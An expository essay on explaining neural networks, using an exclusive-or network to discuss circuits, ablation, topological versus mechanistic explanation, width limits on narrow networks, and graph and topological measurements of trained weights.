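# The limits of explaining neural networks by their structure and collective dynamics

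## Networks, their parts, and what counts as explaining them

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through many simple units joined by weighted connections. Psychologists who use such programs to study the mind call them connectionist models. Engineers use them to recognise images, play games and generate text. The people who run a network can read every connection in it and record every number it computes. Davies and Khakzar (2024) still describe networks as black boxes in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, because nobody can tell what the connections and numbers accomplish just by looking at them. Explaining a network means using that complete record of its parts to work out why it behaves as it does.

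### Units, layers and training

A unit, or neuron, is one node of the network. Each connection into it has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the sending unit affects it and in which direction. The unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which it passes to other units through its outgoing connections.

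Units usually stand in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the result, and the layers in between consist of hidden units. One line of algebra covers a whole layer:

h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of activations from the layer below, and W is a table of weights with one row for each unit in the layer. The list b contains each unit's bias, a constant that shifts the unit's sum up or down. The function f acts on each sum separately, and h is the list of activations that the layer passes on.

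In a feedforward network, activations travel only from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections within a layer or back to an earlier one, so a unit's activation depends partly on the network's previous activity. A recurrent network's activity can settle into a stable pattern or keep changing.

Researchers train large networks rather than setting their weights by hand. ResNet-50, a popular network for recognising images, has over 23 million adjustable numbers, according to Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*. To train a network, researchers choose a measure of error, feed in examples, and apply a learning rule that changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. The most common rule, backpropagation, works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. No one decides what a given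 hidden unit should respond to. That is why, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers typically do not know how their own models perform a task.

### A network for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A single unit that switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold cannot compute it. If the weights are w1 and w2 and the threshold is t, the unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t is greater than 0. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so w1 and w2 are each at least t. But then w1 + w2 is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are 1, and it should stay off.

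Two hidden units solve this problem. The first, h1, is 1 if x1 + x2 is at least 0.5, and the second, h2, is 1 if x1 + x2 is at least 1.5. The output is 1 if h1 − h2 is at least 0.5. In the notation above, both rows of W are (1, 1), b is (−0.5, −1.5), and f gives 1 for any sum of zero or more and 0 otherwise. The results for the four possible inputs are as follows.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | output |
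|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h1 is on when at least one input is on, and h2 is on when both are. The output unit subtracts h2 from h1, so it is on when exactly one input is on, which is the definition of exclusive-or. This short explanation covers what every part does and how the parts together produce the network's behaviour for every input.

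The explanation also shows which details matter. Since x1 + x2 can only be 0, 1 or 2, the network would compute the same function if the threshold of h1 were 0.7 or the threshold of h2 were 1.7. But if the threshold of h2 were 2.5, h2 would never come on, and the network would compute ordinary "or".

McClelland (2009), in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, calls exclusive-or the simplest problem that Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine, the Perceptron, could not solve. Rosenblatt had assumed on-off units like those above. Their sudden jump has no derivative, so a learning rule had no slope of error to follow. Later researchers used units with graded activations, which made backpropagation possible. As McClelland remembers it, the psychologist David Rumelhart first tried backpropagation on exclusive-or for several hours and concluded that it did not work. About a year later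 he ran it overnight on a faster computer, and by morning it had solved the problem.

### Three meanings of "structure"

Researchers may use "structure" to mean a network's architecture graph, its trained weights, or the pattern of its activity on data. The exclusive-or network shows how much these three kinds of structure can differ.

The architecture graph records which units connect to which. In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, the psychologist Christopher Green (2001) works through an example with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and six connections. The hidden units pass on their sums unchanged, and the output unit switches on when its sum exceeds 1.0. For inputs 1 and 0, the output unit receives 1.07 and switches on. Green doesn't work out the other cases, but the same arithmetic gives 0 for inputs 0 and 0, 0.61 for 0 and 1, and 1.68 for 1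 and 1. The output therefore always matches the first input, even though the network has the same graph as the exclusive-or network.

The graph still limits what a network can learn, and how easily. Doerig and colleagues count 2^(N×N) possible wiring patterns for N units when each connection is either present or absent. For eight units, that is more than 18 quintillion patterns. Researchers narrow these possibilities before training. In a convolutional network, for example, groups of units detect the same feature at different places in an image, so what the network learns about a feature in one place applies to the others.

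Once the graph and the function f are given, the weights and biases determine the output for every input, but quite different weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose one hidden unit turns on when x1 − x2 is at least 0.5, the other turns on when x2 − x1 is at least 0.5, and the output is 1 when either is on. This network also computes exclusive-or on the same graph, but one of its hidden units responds when only the first input is on, and the other when only the second is on.

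A network's activity depends on its inputs as well as its weights. If someone recorded the original network on every input except (1, 1), h2 would stay at 0, and the recording would fit a network for ordinary "or" just as well.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. In the original exclusive-or network, the two input units, h1 and the output unit form a circuit for "switch on when one input is on". This circuit matches the whole network's output on three of the four input pairs but not on (1, 1), so whether it is a good circuit depends on which input pairs the behaviour includes.

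Researchers test such proposals by intervening on the network. In an ablation, they remove a unit, or fix its activation at a constant, and see what changes. With h2 fixed at 0, the network computes ordinary "or", so it gets only (1, 1) wrong. With h2 fixed at 1, it outputs 0 for all four inputs, so it gets (0, 1) and (1, 0) wrong but (1, 1) right. The two ablations suggest different roles for the same unit, so a report of an ablation has to include the constant.

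Patching replaces an activation with the one the network had on another input. If we run the network on (1, 1) but give h2 the value it had on (1, 0), which is 0, the output changes from 0 to 1. If we instead give h1 its value from (1, 0), nothing changes, because h1 was on in both cases. The two inputs therefore produce different outputs through their effect on h2.

These interventions also help determine whether a unit represents something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activation must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. h2 meets all three for the property "both inputs are on". Its activation matches the property exactly, ablating it at 0 makes the answer to (1, 1) wrong, and patching a 1 into it during a run on (1, 0) makes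 the network respond as if both inputs were on.

Matching only the network's outputs is a weaker standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match too. For example, the explanation "at least one but not both" predicts every output of the alternative exclusive-or network above, but it misdescribes that network's hidden units, which respond to "only the first" and "only the second".

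### Mechanistic, topological and statistical explanation

A mechanistic explanation describes which parts do what and how they produce a behaviour together. The account of h1 and h2 is an example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require such an explanation to run from cause to effect without gaps.

A topological explanation describes how a network's behaviour would differ if some property of its connectivity or shape were different. For example, a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, whatever its weights. The proof relies on the inputs feeding the output directly rather than on any particular weight, and the limitation disappears once hidden units are added between them.

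Statistical explanation concerns what makes an outcome more or less probable. By the criterion that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, X is relevant to Y if the probability of Y given X differs from the probability of Y. If the four possible inputs to the exclusive-or network are equally likely, the output is 1 with probability one half. That probability falls to zero given that h2 is on, but stays at one half given that x1 is on. x1 is therefore irrelevant by this criterion, even though flipping it always flips the output. The criterion can miss a cause that acts only in combination with another. Statistical questions are most useful for whole populations of networks, where the aim is to predict what a network of a certain size and training will typically do.

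### Is a working network a theory?

Psychologists argued about how to explain networks long before anyone tried to explain a language model. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the founding work of modern connectionism. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes the programme's aim as explaining behaviour without building in rules, variables or symbols, and letting useful representations emerge in patterns of activity across many units. This approach had advantages over programs made of explicit rules. Green trained a network on 80% of a standard set of logical transformations, and it performed the remaining 20% correctly. Networks also tended to keep working, with some loss of accuracy, after damage that would stop a rule-based program.

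McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that a network is neither a theory of human cognition nor a simulation of one, although it may help researchers develop a theory. A network may reproduce the errors people make in reading, but its success could come from the psychological hypothesis under study or from incidental choices such as the number of units and the learning rule. Until researchers know which, they have not explained the errors.

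In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green makes a similar point by comparing a network with a rule-based grammar. The grammar contains a rule for attaching nouns because without it the sentences come out ungrammatical, but a network would probably do just as well without its unit 123. Nor does the success of a network with 326 units confirm that the mind uses 326 of anything. Green imagines a historian whose network, with 72 hidden units, correctly predicts which uprisings become revolutions. The historian has learned very little about revolution unless he can interpret what happens inside the network.

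The exclusive-or network would satisfy Green because there is a reason for each of its units, but most trained networks would not. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that Green was looking for the theory in the wrong place. He argued that scientists put forward theories, and that they can treat a trained network as an experimental subject whose properties they have to discover. His main example was deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients make both visual errors and errors of meaning. Hinton and Shallice had reproduced this combination by damaging a recurrent network that mapped written words to meanings. Plaut and Shallice then varied the task, the architecture, the training procedure and the way of evaluating the network, and the pattern of errors persisted through nearly all of these changes. It depended on the networks having learned stable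 attractors, which are patterns of activity that the networks settled into and that corresponded to word meanings.

This is a good reply to Green, because the experiments identified which details were optional. It also supports McCloskey to a considerable degree, because the original match with the patients didn't reveal its cause, and finding it took further experiments. The resulting explanation describes the joint activity of many units without specifying what unit 123 does.

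McClelland later wrote that a good fit never shows that a model is the true explanation of the data. He had seen this in his own early work. Psychologists had taken an additive pattern in reaction times as evidence that the mind works in separate stages, each finishing before the next begins, but his model, in which information flowed continuously from stage to stage, generally produced the same pattern.

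The dispute began with small networks and continues over much larger ones. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) notes that some cognitive scientists now regard the architectures behind large language models as the best available theories of natural language. Researchers who study such a model for its own sake can set aside whether it resembles a mind. They still face McCloskey's problem, because a system's ability to produce fluent text does not explain how it does so.

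### The full trace

Writing out every step of a network's computation always gives an explanation of its output. On the input (1, 1), the exclusive-or network computes 1 + 1 = 2. This is at least 0.5, so h1 = 1, and at least 1.5, so h2 = 1. Then 1 − 1 = 0, which is less than 0.5, so the output is 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of record the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. It is correct and omits nothing, but they add that it is typically neither concise nor illuminating. Davies and Khakzar likewise consider it trivial to call the whole computation the network's algorithm.

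One limitation is that a trace covers only one combination of inputs. Four traces cover every case for the exclusive-or network, but a network with 100 on-off inputs would need 2^100, or about 10^30. A trace also doesn't show how far each number could change without affecting the outputs. The lines above don't show that the threshold on h1 could be 0.7 instead of 0.5, or that the one on h2 could not be 2.5 instead of 1.5. A reader could check every step of an equally complete trace of Green's five-unit network for the inputs 1 and 0 without noticing that the second input never makes a difference.

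An explanation has to be shorter than what it explains. McClelland recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers seeking ever more detail produce maps as large as the land itself. Such a map is no easier to use than the land. But brevity is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a compressed computer file does not obviously give more understanding than the original. The phrase "at least one but not both" is short and also lets a person predict all four outputs and the effect of each ablation. How much an explanation may leave out depends on its use. An engineer who wants to monitor or steer a network can accept a rougher account than one who must guarantee how a safety-critical system will behave.

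## What connectivity alone can explain

A topological explanation leaves out the weights that a full trace includes, so one explanation can cover many systems. Philosophers of science developed the idea for epidemics, ecosystems and brains, and some now apply it to artificial neural networks.

### Kostić's four conditions

According to the philosopher Daniel Kostić, in *Topological Explanations*, a's being F topologically explains why b is G exactly when four conditions hold (a and b are often the same thing):

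- T1: a has F, and F is a topological property.
- T2: b has G, and G is an empirical property.
- T3: if a had had F′ instead of F, b would have had G′ instead of G.
- T4: the fact that a has F answers the question of why b has G.

His standard example is the speed of an epidemic. In a small-world network, most links join members of the same cluster, but a few long-range links keep the path between any two members short. An infection therefore spreads faster through a population whose contacts form such a network than it would if people met only their neighbours. The shape of the contact network explains why the infection spread as fast as it did.

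T1 separates topological explanations from other kinds, such as statistical ones, and T2 requires the thing explained to be a fact about the world. T3 is the most important condition. Rabiza (2026) applies the schema to artificial networks in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* and stresses that a correlation between F and G is not enough for T3. A falling barometer goes with storms, but changing the reading would not change the weather. Researchers can support T3 by intervening on the system, by simulating it, or, as in Rabiza's clearest example, by proving mathematically that the outcome had to follow.

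### One hidden unit is too few

In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah (2014) looked for datasets that a narrow network cannot classify, however many layers it has. In his simplest example, the input is a single number. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3. Class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1.

Suppose that every hidden layer has one unit, which turns the number z from the layer below into f(wz + b). A function is monotone if its output never falls as its input rises, or never rises as its input rises. For any weight w, wz + b is monotone in z because its graph is a straight line. Applying one monotone function after another gives a monotone function, so if f is monotone, each layer is too, and so is the whole chain of layers, g.

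Class B contains −0.8 and 0.8, and class A contains 0. Because g is monotone, g(0) lies between g(−0.8) and g(0.8), or equals one of them. To separate the classes, the output unit needs a threshold with g(0) on one side and the other two values on the other. No such threshold exists, so the network cannot separate the classes at any depth or with any weights.

A layer of two units solves the problem. Let h1 turn on when x is at least −1/2 and h2 when x is at least 1/2, and let the output be 1 when h1 − h2 is at least 0.5. Both units are off to the left of A, only h1 is on in A, and both are on to the right of A. The exclusive-or network works the same way, with x1 + x2 in place of x, and has to pick out the middle value, 1, from 0 and 2.

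Rabiza fills in Kostić's schema as follows. The network has one hidden unit (T1) and fails to classify the data accurately (T2). If it had two or more hidden units, it would classify the data accurately (T3). The number of hidden units is the answer to the question of why the network fails (T4).

T3 is false as stated. A network with two hidden layers of one unit each has two hidden units, but the proof shows that it fails. Success depends on the width of the widest layer rather than the number of units. Even a layer of two units doesn't guarantee success, because both might turn on at 1/2. The proof supports only the claim that a wider network *could* separate the classes.

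Kostić's treatment of mathematical necessity offers a way to fix this problem. He allows explanations of why something is impossible, as long as the impossibility concerns a real system. We can then ask why no choice of weights lets this network separate A from B. If one of its layers had contained two units, some choice of weights would have separated them. T3 holds for this revised question.

### A disc inside a ring

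In Olah's two-dimensional example, class A is a disc of radius 1/3, and class B is a ring around it with an inner radius of 2/3 and an outer radius of 1. He claims that a network needs a layer of at least three units to classify these points, regardless of depth.

Suppose no layer has more than two units and every activation function is continuous and strictly increasing, like the S-shaped function tanh. Each 2×2 weight matrix is either invertible or singular.

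If every matrix is invertible, each layer is a homeomorphism, meaning that it stretches and bends the plane but never tears it or folds it over. The layers therefore turn a circle that lies within the ring and surrounds the disc into a closed loop, with the centre of the disc still inside. The output unit separates the two classes with a straight line. If the whole loop is on the class B side of the line, so is everything inside it, and the network puts the centre of the disc in class B.

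If some matrices are singular, the centre of the disc is still inside the loop before the first of them acts. A singular matrix flattens the plane by sending all the points on some line to one place, and it does the same to every parallel line. One of these lines passes through the centre, and it must cross the loop to reach infinity. So a point of A and a point of B land on the same spot, and no later layer can separate them. A layer with only one unit flattens the plane in the same way.

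Three hidden units are enough to separate the disc from the ring. An equilateral triangle whose sides all touch the disc has its corners exactly 2/3 from the centre, where the ring begins. Each unit turns on for points beyond a different side of this triangle, so every point of the ring turns on at least one unit and no point of the disc turns on any.

### The scope of the result

Olah's proof does not cover ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Because ReLU turns many inputs into 0, a ReLU layer is not a homeomorphism. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved a result for networks that are no wider than the number of inputs and use either ReLU or a continuous, strictly monotone activation. Every connected piece of the region such a network assigns to a class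 extends to infinity. In Olah's example, the piece that contains the disc would have to cross the ring, so the network would misclassify part of the ring.

A similar limit applies when a network's output is a quantity instead of a class. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) shows that a deep network no wider than its input cannot approximate any function with a bounded level set. A level set is the set of all inputs that give a certain output, like a contour line on a map. Such a network could not learn the height of a single round hill, for example, because the hill's contours are closed loops.

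Rabiza wrongly generalizes from Olah's two examples that n-dimensional data always require n + 1 units in the hidden layer. If a straight line separates two classes in the plane, a single output unit can classify them without any hidden units. The rule also fails for some data that a line cannot separate. Exclusive-or has two inputs, and the network in the previous section computes it with two hidden units, one fewer than the rule requires. That network outputs 1 on a diagonal strip that extends infinitely in both directions, which is the kind of region that Beise and colleagues' theorem allows.

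The examples support a narrower rule. If one class completely surrounds part of another in n dimensions, a plain layered network with these kinds of activations needs a layer of at least n + 1 units to classify every point correctly. That many units may still not be enough. If the disc had a radius of 0.9 and the ring began at 1, any triangle enclosing the disc would cut into the ring, so a single hidden layer of three on-off units would fail.

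Two classes can also be entangled without either surrounding the other. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) proves that no network with layers of three units and monotone activations, including ReLU, can separate two interlocking rings in three-dimensional space. The linking number of two curves counts how many times one winds through the other. It is nonzero for the interlocking rings but zero for any two curves that a flat plane separates. Invertible layers and monotone activations can change its sign but not its size, unless they make the curves collide, and singular layers always make linked curves collide.

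All of these results concern perfect classification. Olah's two-unit network still classified about 80% of the points correctly, and he suspected a network could do far better by stretching the tangled parts until they were very thin. Engineers can also add units. Ren and Lim point out that neural networks for molecular dynamics turn three spatial coordinates into 64 to 384 features, which leaves plenty of room to undo such tangles.

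### Is width a topological property?

Rabiza calls a property topological if it stays the same under every transformation that preserves the relevant structure (condition T1). The number of units meets this condition, because redrawing a graph or relabelling its units doesn't change how many there are. Yet that number doesn't show how the units are connected. Every other fact about the bare graph also meets the condition, so T1 excludes very little.

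Dimension is a better candidate. A layer's width is the dimension of the space in which it represents the data, and Ren and Lim note that dimension is a topological invariant. For example, no homeomorphism turns a plane into three-dimensional space. Olah's argument combines this property of the network with a topological property of the data, that B surrounds A.

The argument also depends on the choice of activation function, which isn't topological. A single hidden unit that outputs |x| separates the one-dimensional classes, since |x| is at most 1/3 in class A and at least 2/3 in class B. The graph is the same as before, so the network's width explains its failure only if we hold the kind of activation fixed.

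Even with monotone activations, other features of the architecture matter besides width. Ren and Lim show with the identity |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x) that skip connections, which carry a number past a layer unchanged, can fold a space. A network with one hidden ReLU unit and a direct connection from input to output can compute this sum and separate the classes. This network is a counterexample to Rabiza's claim that no other architecture could produce the same result in such a minimal case. It is still good evidence that connectivity matters, because the hidden unit could not separate the classes without the added connection.

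### The same graph with a different function

Green's five-unit network has the same graph as the exclusive-or network but computes a different function. The exclusive-or network will also compute "and" if we change the output weights on h1 and h2 from 1 and −1 to 0 and 1, because the output then matches h2, which computes "and".

The network still computes "and" if the weights are 0.1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, so that every connection carries a signal. When one input is on, the output unit receives 0.1, which is below its threshold of 0.5. When both are on, it receives 1.1. The example therefore holds even if a weight of 0 doesn't count as a connection.

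No property of the graph can explain why a network computes exclusive-or rather than "and", because T3 requires F to differ when the behaviour differs, and here F is the same in both cases. The graph can, however, explain why a single threshold unit can compute "and" but not exclusive-or, because that contrast depends on what the architecture allows.

Training an ordinary densely connected network changes its weights but not its graph. The network has the same graph before training, when its weights are random and it performs at chance, and after training, when it performs well. So you can't tell from the graph what the network has learned, although the graph does limit what it can learn.

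In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) make the same distinction between the architecture that programmers specify in advance and the structure that emerges in training, and argue that safety depends on understanding the latter. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this error. The researchers traced it to units that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. CLIP had the same connections before training, when it had not yet learned to respond to the pictures or the words.

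A defender of topological explanation can reply that trained weights and activations have shapes of their own. Rabiza discusses several studies that measure these shapes but concludes that many offer only "candidate explanations" because they do not establish T3. Such studies go beyond the bare graph, and researchers must train the network before taking the measurements.

### Mechanists and autonomists

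Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation that meets all four of Kostić's conditions is a distinct kind of explanation or a mechanistic one stated in abstract terms. Kostić calls those who think it is distinct "autonomists", and counts himself, Kareem Khalifa and Philippe Huneman among them.

Huneman argues that a mathematical property can constrain every mechanism a system might have, so that no particular mechanism could explain why the outcome occurs. His example is an ecosystem whose food web is a small-world network, which keeps the ecosystem stable when random species die out. The separability proof fits this description well. Someone who traced one failing network step by step would learn how that network failed, but not that every other choice of weights would fail too.

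Kostić agrees with Huneman's conclusion but objects to how he reaches it. Huneman's account requires us to consider what would happen if a theorem were false, and philosophers have no settled way to evaluate such claims. Kostić instead asks what would happen if the ecosystem had a different network. In Olah's example, this means imagining a wider layer, which an engineer can build, rather than imagining that monotone functions combine differently.

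Rabiza's case for explaining neural networks topologically rests on their size. He doubts that researchers can always break very large models into components, and he draws on Charles Rathkopf's argument that topological explanation suits systems whose parts cannot be separated. A topological property gives people fewer variables to track, and it can hold across many networks with different weights. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), Rabiza had recommended breaking networks into components and working out what each one does. He now regards the mechanistic and topological approaches as answers to different questions.

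Carl Craver, a leading mechanist, objects that many network models do not represent working parts. In some models of the brain, the nodes are regions that are convenient to measure, and the links are correlations between their activity. Craver considers such models evidence about a mechanism, much as a barometer reading is evidence of a storm. His objection applies little to Olah's example, because the units do the computing and the connections carry their effects.

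Other mechanists accept that topological explanations explain, but count them as mechanistic. Carlos Zednik regards them as sketches of mechanisms. In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, Krickel, de Bruin and Douw reply that a sketch should improve as researchers fill in the details, and that topological explanations often don't. Their example is a study of Alzheimer's disease in which patients whose most highly connected brain regions had lost more connections tended to have lower cognitive scores. Listing every connection in every patient's brain would add nothing to this explanation.

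Krickel and colleagues propose that a mechanistic explanation should answer a contrastive question, such as why some patients have cognitive deficits and others do not. Researchers compare the actual mechanism with the most similar one that would produce the other outcome, then keep only the differences that all mechanisms for that other outcome share. If topological terms describe these differences best, the explanation is both topological and mechanistic, and already complete. Every plain network with monotone activations that separates Olah's one-dimensional classes has a layer of at least two units. On Krickel and colleagues' account, width would therefore belong in a mechanistic explanation of why a narrower network fails.

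Kostić and Khalifa set stricter conditions for counting a network model as mechanistic. Its nodes must stand for the entities and activities of a mechanism, its links must stand for interactions between them, the model must specify how their organisation produces the phenomenon, and the phenomenon must belong to a higher level than the parts. Olah's network arguably meets all four conditions, and Rabiza himself says that the topology of such a simple network directly mirrors its causal structure. The example is therefore a good topological explanation but weak evidence that topological explanations are independent of mechanisms.

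Kostić also has an argument that doesn't depend on this test. Mechanists often treat topology as the organisation of a mechanism. He argues that if a difference in organisation explains an outcome while everything else about the mechanism stays fixed, then the topology explains the outcome, and the mechanist has conceded the point. But a mechanist can accept that organisation makes the difference and add that it does so only because it organises parts that act on one another. This seems right in Olah's example, since replacing a monotone unit with one that computes |x| removes the obstacle.

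### The direction of explanation

Craver and Mark Povich raise a different problem, which is that explanations run in one direction, while a mathematical derivation can often run in both. The theorem and the fact that a network is one unit wide imply that it fails to separate A from B. The same theorem and the fact that a plain network with monotone activations does separate them imply that it has a layer of at least two units. Both derivations are valid, but the network's success doesn't explain why it has that layer. Craver and Povich conclude that mathematics alone cannot account for the direction of explanation, and that an explanation must be backed by how the world produces the outcome.

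Kostić and Khalifa answer that the four conditions already make the explanation run in only one direction, because the reversed argument fails three of them. It fails T1 because it starts from success at classification, which is not a topological property. It fails T3 because the layer would still have had two units if poor training had left the network unable to separate the classes. It fails T4 because someone who asks why the layer has two units wants to know about the engineer's choice.

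The appeal to T1 is the weakest of these replies. It shows that the reversed argument is not a *topological* explanation, but leaves open whether it explains in some other way. The appeal to T3 is much better because it identifies a real asymmetry. Changing a network's architecture changes what the network can do, but retraining it to perform differently leaves the architecture unchanged. Craver and Povich could still ask why this asymmetry holds. For an artificial network, the obvious answer is causal, since engineers fix the architecture before training and the units then produce the behaviour.

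## What graph and shape measurements of trained networks show

Ordinary training leaves a network's graph unchanged, so researchers study what a network has learned by measuring its weights or activity. Others train many networks with different graphs and compare how well they perform. These studies rely on correlations or manipulations of the network, which are weaker evidence than the mathematical proof behind Olah's result about narrow networks.

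### Measuring a graph

The simplest measurements treat a network as units joined by links. A unit's degree is the number of links it has. The distance between two units is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and the average path length is the mean distance over all pairs. A unit's eccentricity is its distance to the unit farthest from it. Its clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other.

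In a chain of four units, a–b–c–d, the unit farthest from a is d, three links away, so a has an eccentricity of 3. Unit d also has 3, and b and c each have 2. The mean is 2.5 and every value differs from it by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. The next case adds a link between a and c.

| Measure | Chain a–b–c–d | With a link between a and c |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 3 | 4 |
| Highest degree | 2 | 3 |
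| Average path length | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Eccentricity of a, b, c, d | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Variance of eccentricity | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0 | 0.58 |

Adding one link changes every measure in the table. If the network with the extra link performs better, it is hard to tell which of these changes caused the improvement.

Some of the measures are also poorly suited to neural networks. In a plain layered network, all of a unit's neighbours lie in the layers directly before and after its own. No two of these neighbours are linked, so the clustering coefficient is 0 whatever the network computes. Measures that ignore the sign of a weight can also be identical for networks that compute different functions. If we change the output weight on h2 in the exclusive-or network from −1 to 1, the network computes "or", but all degrees, distances and weight sizes stay the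 same.

Neuroscientists face similar problems. Papo and Buldú (2025) write in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* that standard network descriptions of the brain leave out inhibition, among other features. They add that these descriptions usually treat all nodes as alike, which can mislead where individual nodes do the processing.

### Ten thousand random architectures

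Stier and Granitzer (2019), in *Structural Analysis of Sparse Neural Networks*, tested whether graph measures can predict a network's accuracy. They generated 10,000 random graphs of about 50 to 500 units, gave every link a direction so that no path led back to its start, and placed each graph between 784 input units and 10 output units. They trained the networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and then fitted statistical models to predict each network's accuracy from 25 measures of its graph. The best model predicted about 97% of the variation in accuracy among graphs that were not used to fit it.

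Nearly all of this success came from the number of sinks, which are units with no outgoing links inside the random graph. The importance scores of all the measures add up to 1, and the number of sinks scored 0.91, while the variance of eccentricity scored 0.002. When Stier and Granitzer removed the counts of units, links, sources and sinks, the variance of eccentricity rose to 0.30, behind the variance of degree at 0.46. The four counts alone predicted 96.6% of the variation, and adding the other 21 measures raised this only to 97.1%.

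Sinks probably matter because of width. They feed the output units, so a graph with very few sinks compresses everything the network has computed into very few numbers.

Rabiza nevertheless builds a topological explanation on eccentricity. He argues that the network would have been less accurate if the variance in eccentricity had been lower. High variance implies a mixture of short paths, which help training signals travel, and long paths, which allow more processing. This is plausible, and successful architectures with skip connections do have this mixture. But Stier and Granitzer did not vary eccentricity while holding the number of sinks fixed. Their random graphs give good evidence that the graph affects accuracy, but they show only a correlation between eccentricity and accuracy.

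*Deconstructing the Structure of Sparse Neural Networks* (2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of the graph. Researchers took the sparse wirings that several algorithms had found for an image classifier, reset the weights to new random values, and compared the results with random wirings. Wirings from the "lottery ticket" method did no better than random ones, but those from two other methods, DNW and RigL, did, especially when few connections remained. Because the weights had been reset, the wiring itself probably helped. The experiment changed the whole graph at once, so it doesn't show which of the graph's properties is responsible.

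### Clusters in trained weights

If a network's units fell into groups that interacted only weakly, people could study each group largely on its own. Modularity measures how well a network divides into such groups by comparing the number of links inside them with the number expected by chance. Researchers have tested neural networks with a related measure, the n-cut. To calculate it, they divide the total weight of the links leaving each group by the sum of its units' weighted degrees, then add the results. A low n-cut means that the groups are nearly separate.

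Suppose each link in the chain a–b–c–d has a weight of 1, and we split the chain in the middle. One link joins the two halves, and the weighted degrees in each half add up to 3, so the n-cut is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. If the middle link has a weight of only 0.1, each half contributes 0.1/2.1, and the n-cut falls to about 0.1.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained image classifiers usually divide into groups of neurons more cleanly than networks with random initial weights, and often more cleanly than copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. The shuffled copies are an important control because a layer with a few large weights and many small ones is easier to divide, wherever the large ones are.

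The result depends heavily on the data. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared each trained network with 320 shuffled versions of itself. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions. The same was true of two-thirds of the networks trained on MNIST, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The trained networks were still "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

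The comparison with untrained networks suggests that training tends to produce clusters. But an n-cut doesn't show what a cluster does. Finding that out requires intervening on its units.

### Holes in a cloud of points

Weights can also be studied as a geometric shape. A 3×3 filter in a convolutional network has nine weights, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in nine-dimensional space. Thousands of filters then form a cloud of points. Persistent homology describes the shape of this cloud by joining points that lie within a distance r of each other, filling in every triangle whose corners are joined, and then increasing r. Holes appear as r grows and later fill in. The life of a hole is the increase in r between its appearance and its disappearance.

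If four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sides join up and enclose a hole when r reaches 1. When r reaches √2, or about 1.41, the diagonals join as well, triangles fill the square, and the hole disappears, so it has a life of about 0.41. If many points lay close together around a large circle, the hole would appear early and last much longer. Analysts usually treat long-lived holes as part of the real shape and short-lived ones as noise.

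In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks* (2018), Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained 100 small networks on MNIST and pooled their 6,400 first-layer filters. They kept the 30% in the densest regions and found one long-lived loop. The filters around the loop detect edges whose angle rotates gradually from one filter to the next. The same loop dominated 11 of the 12 layers they could analyse in VGG16, a large network trained on photographs. In networks fully trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, however, the first-layer filters formed five clusters instead of a loop.

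Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson then trained three versions of a network on MNIST. They fixed the first-layer filters to positions on an idealised loop in one version and to random values in another, and trained the filters normally in the third. All three versions reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST. The researchers then tested them on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, without further training. The loop version scored 28%, the random version 12% and the normal version 11%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the random and normal versions had transferred almost nothing.

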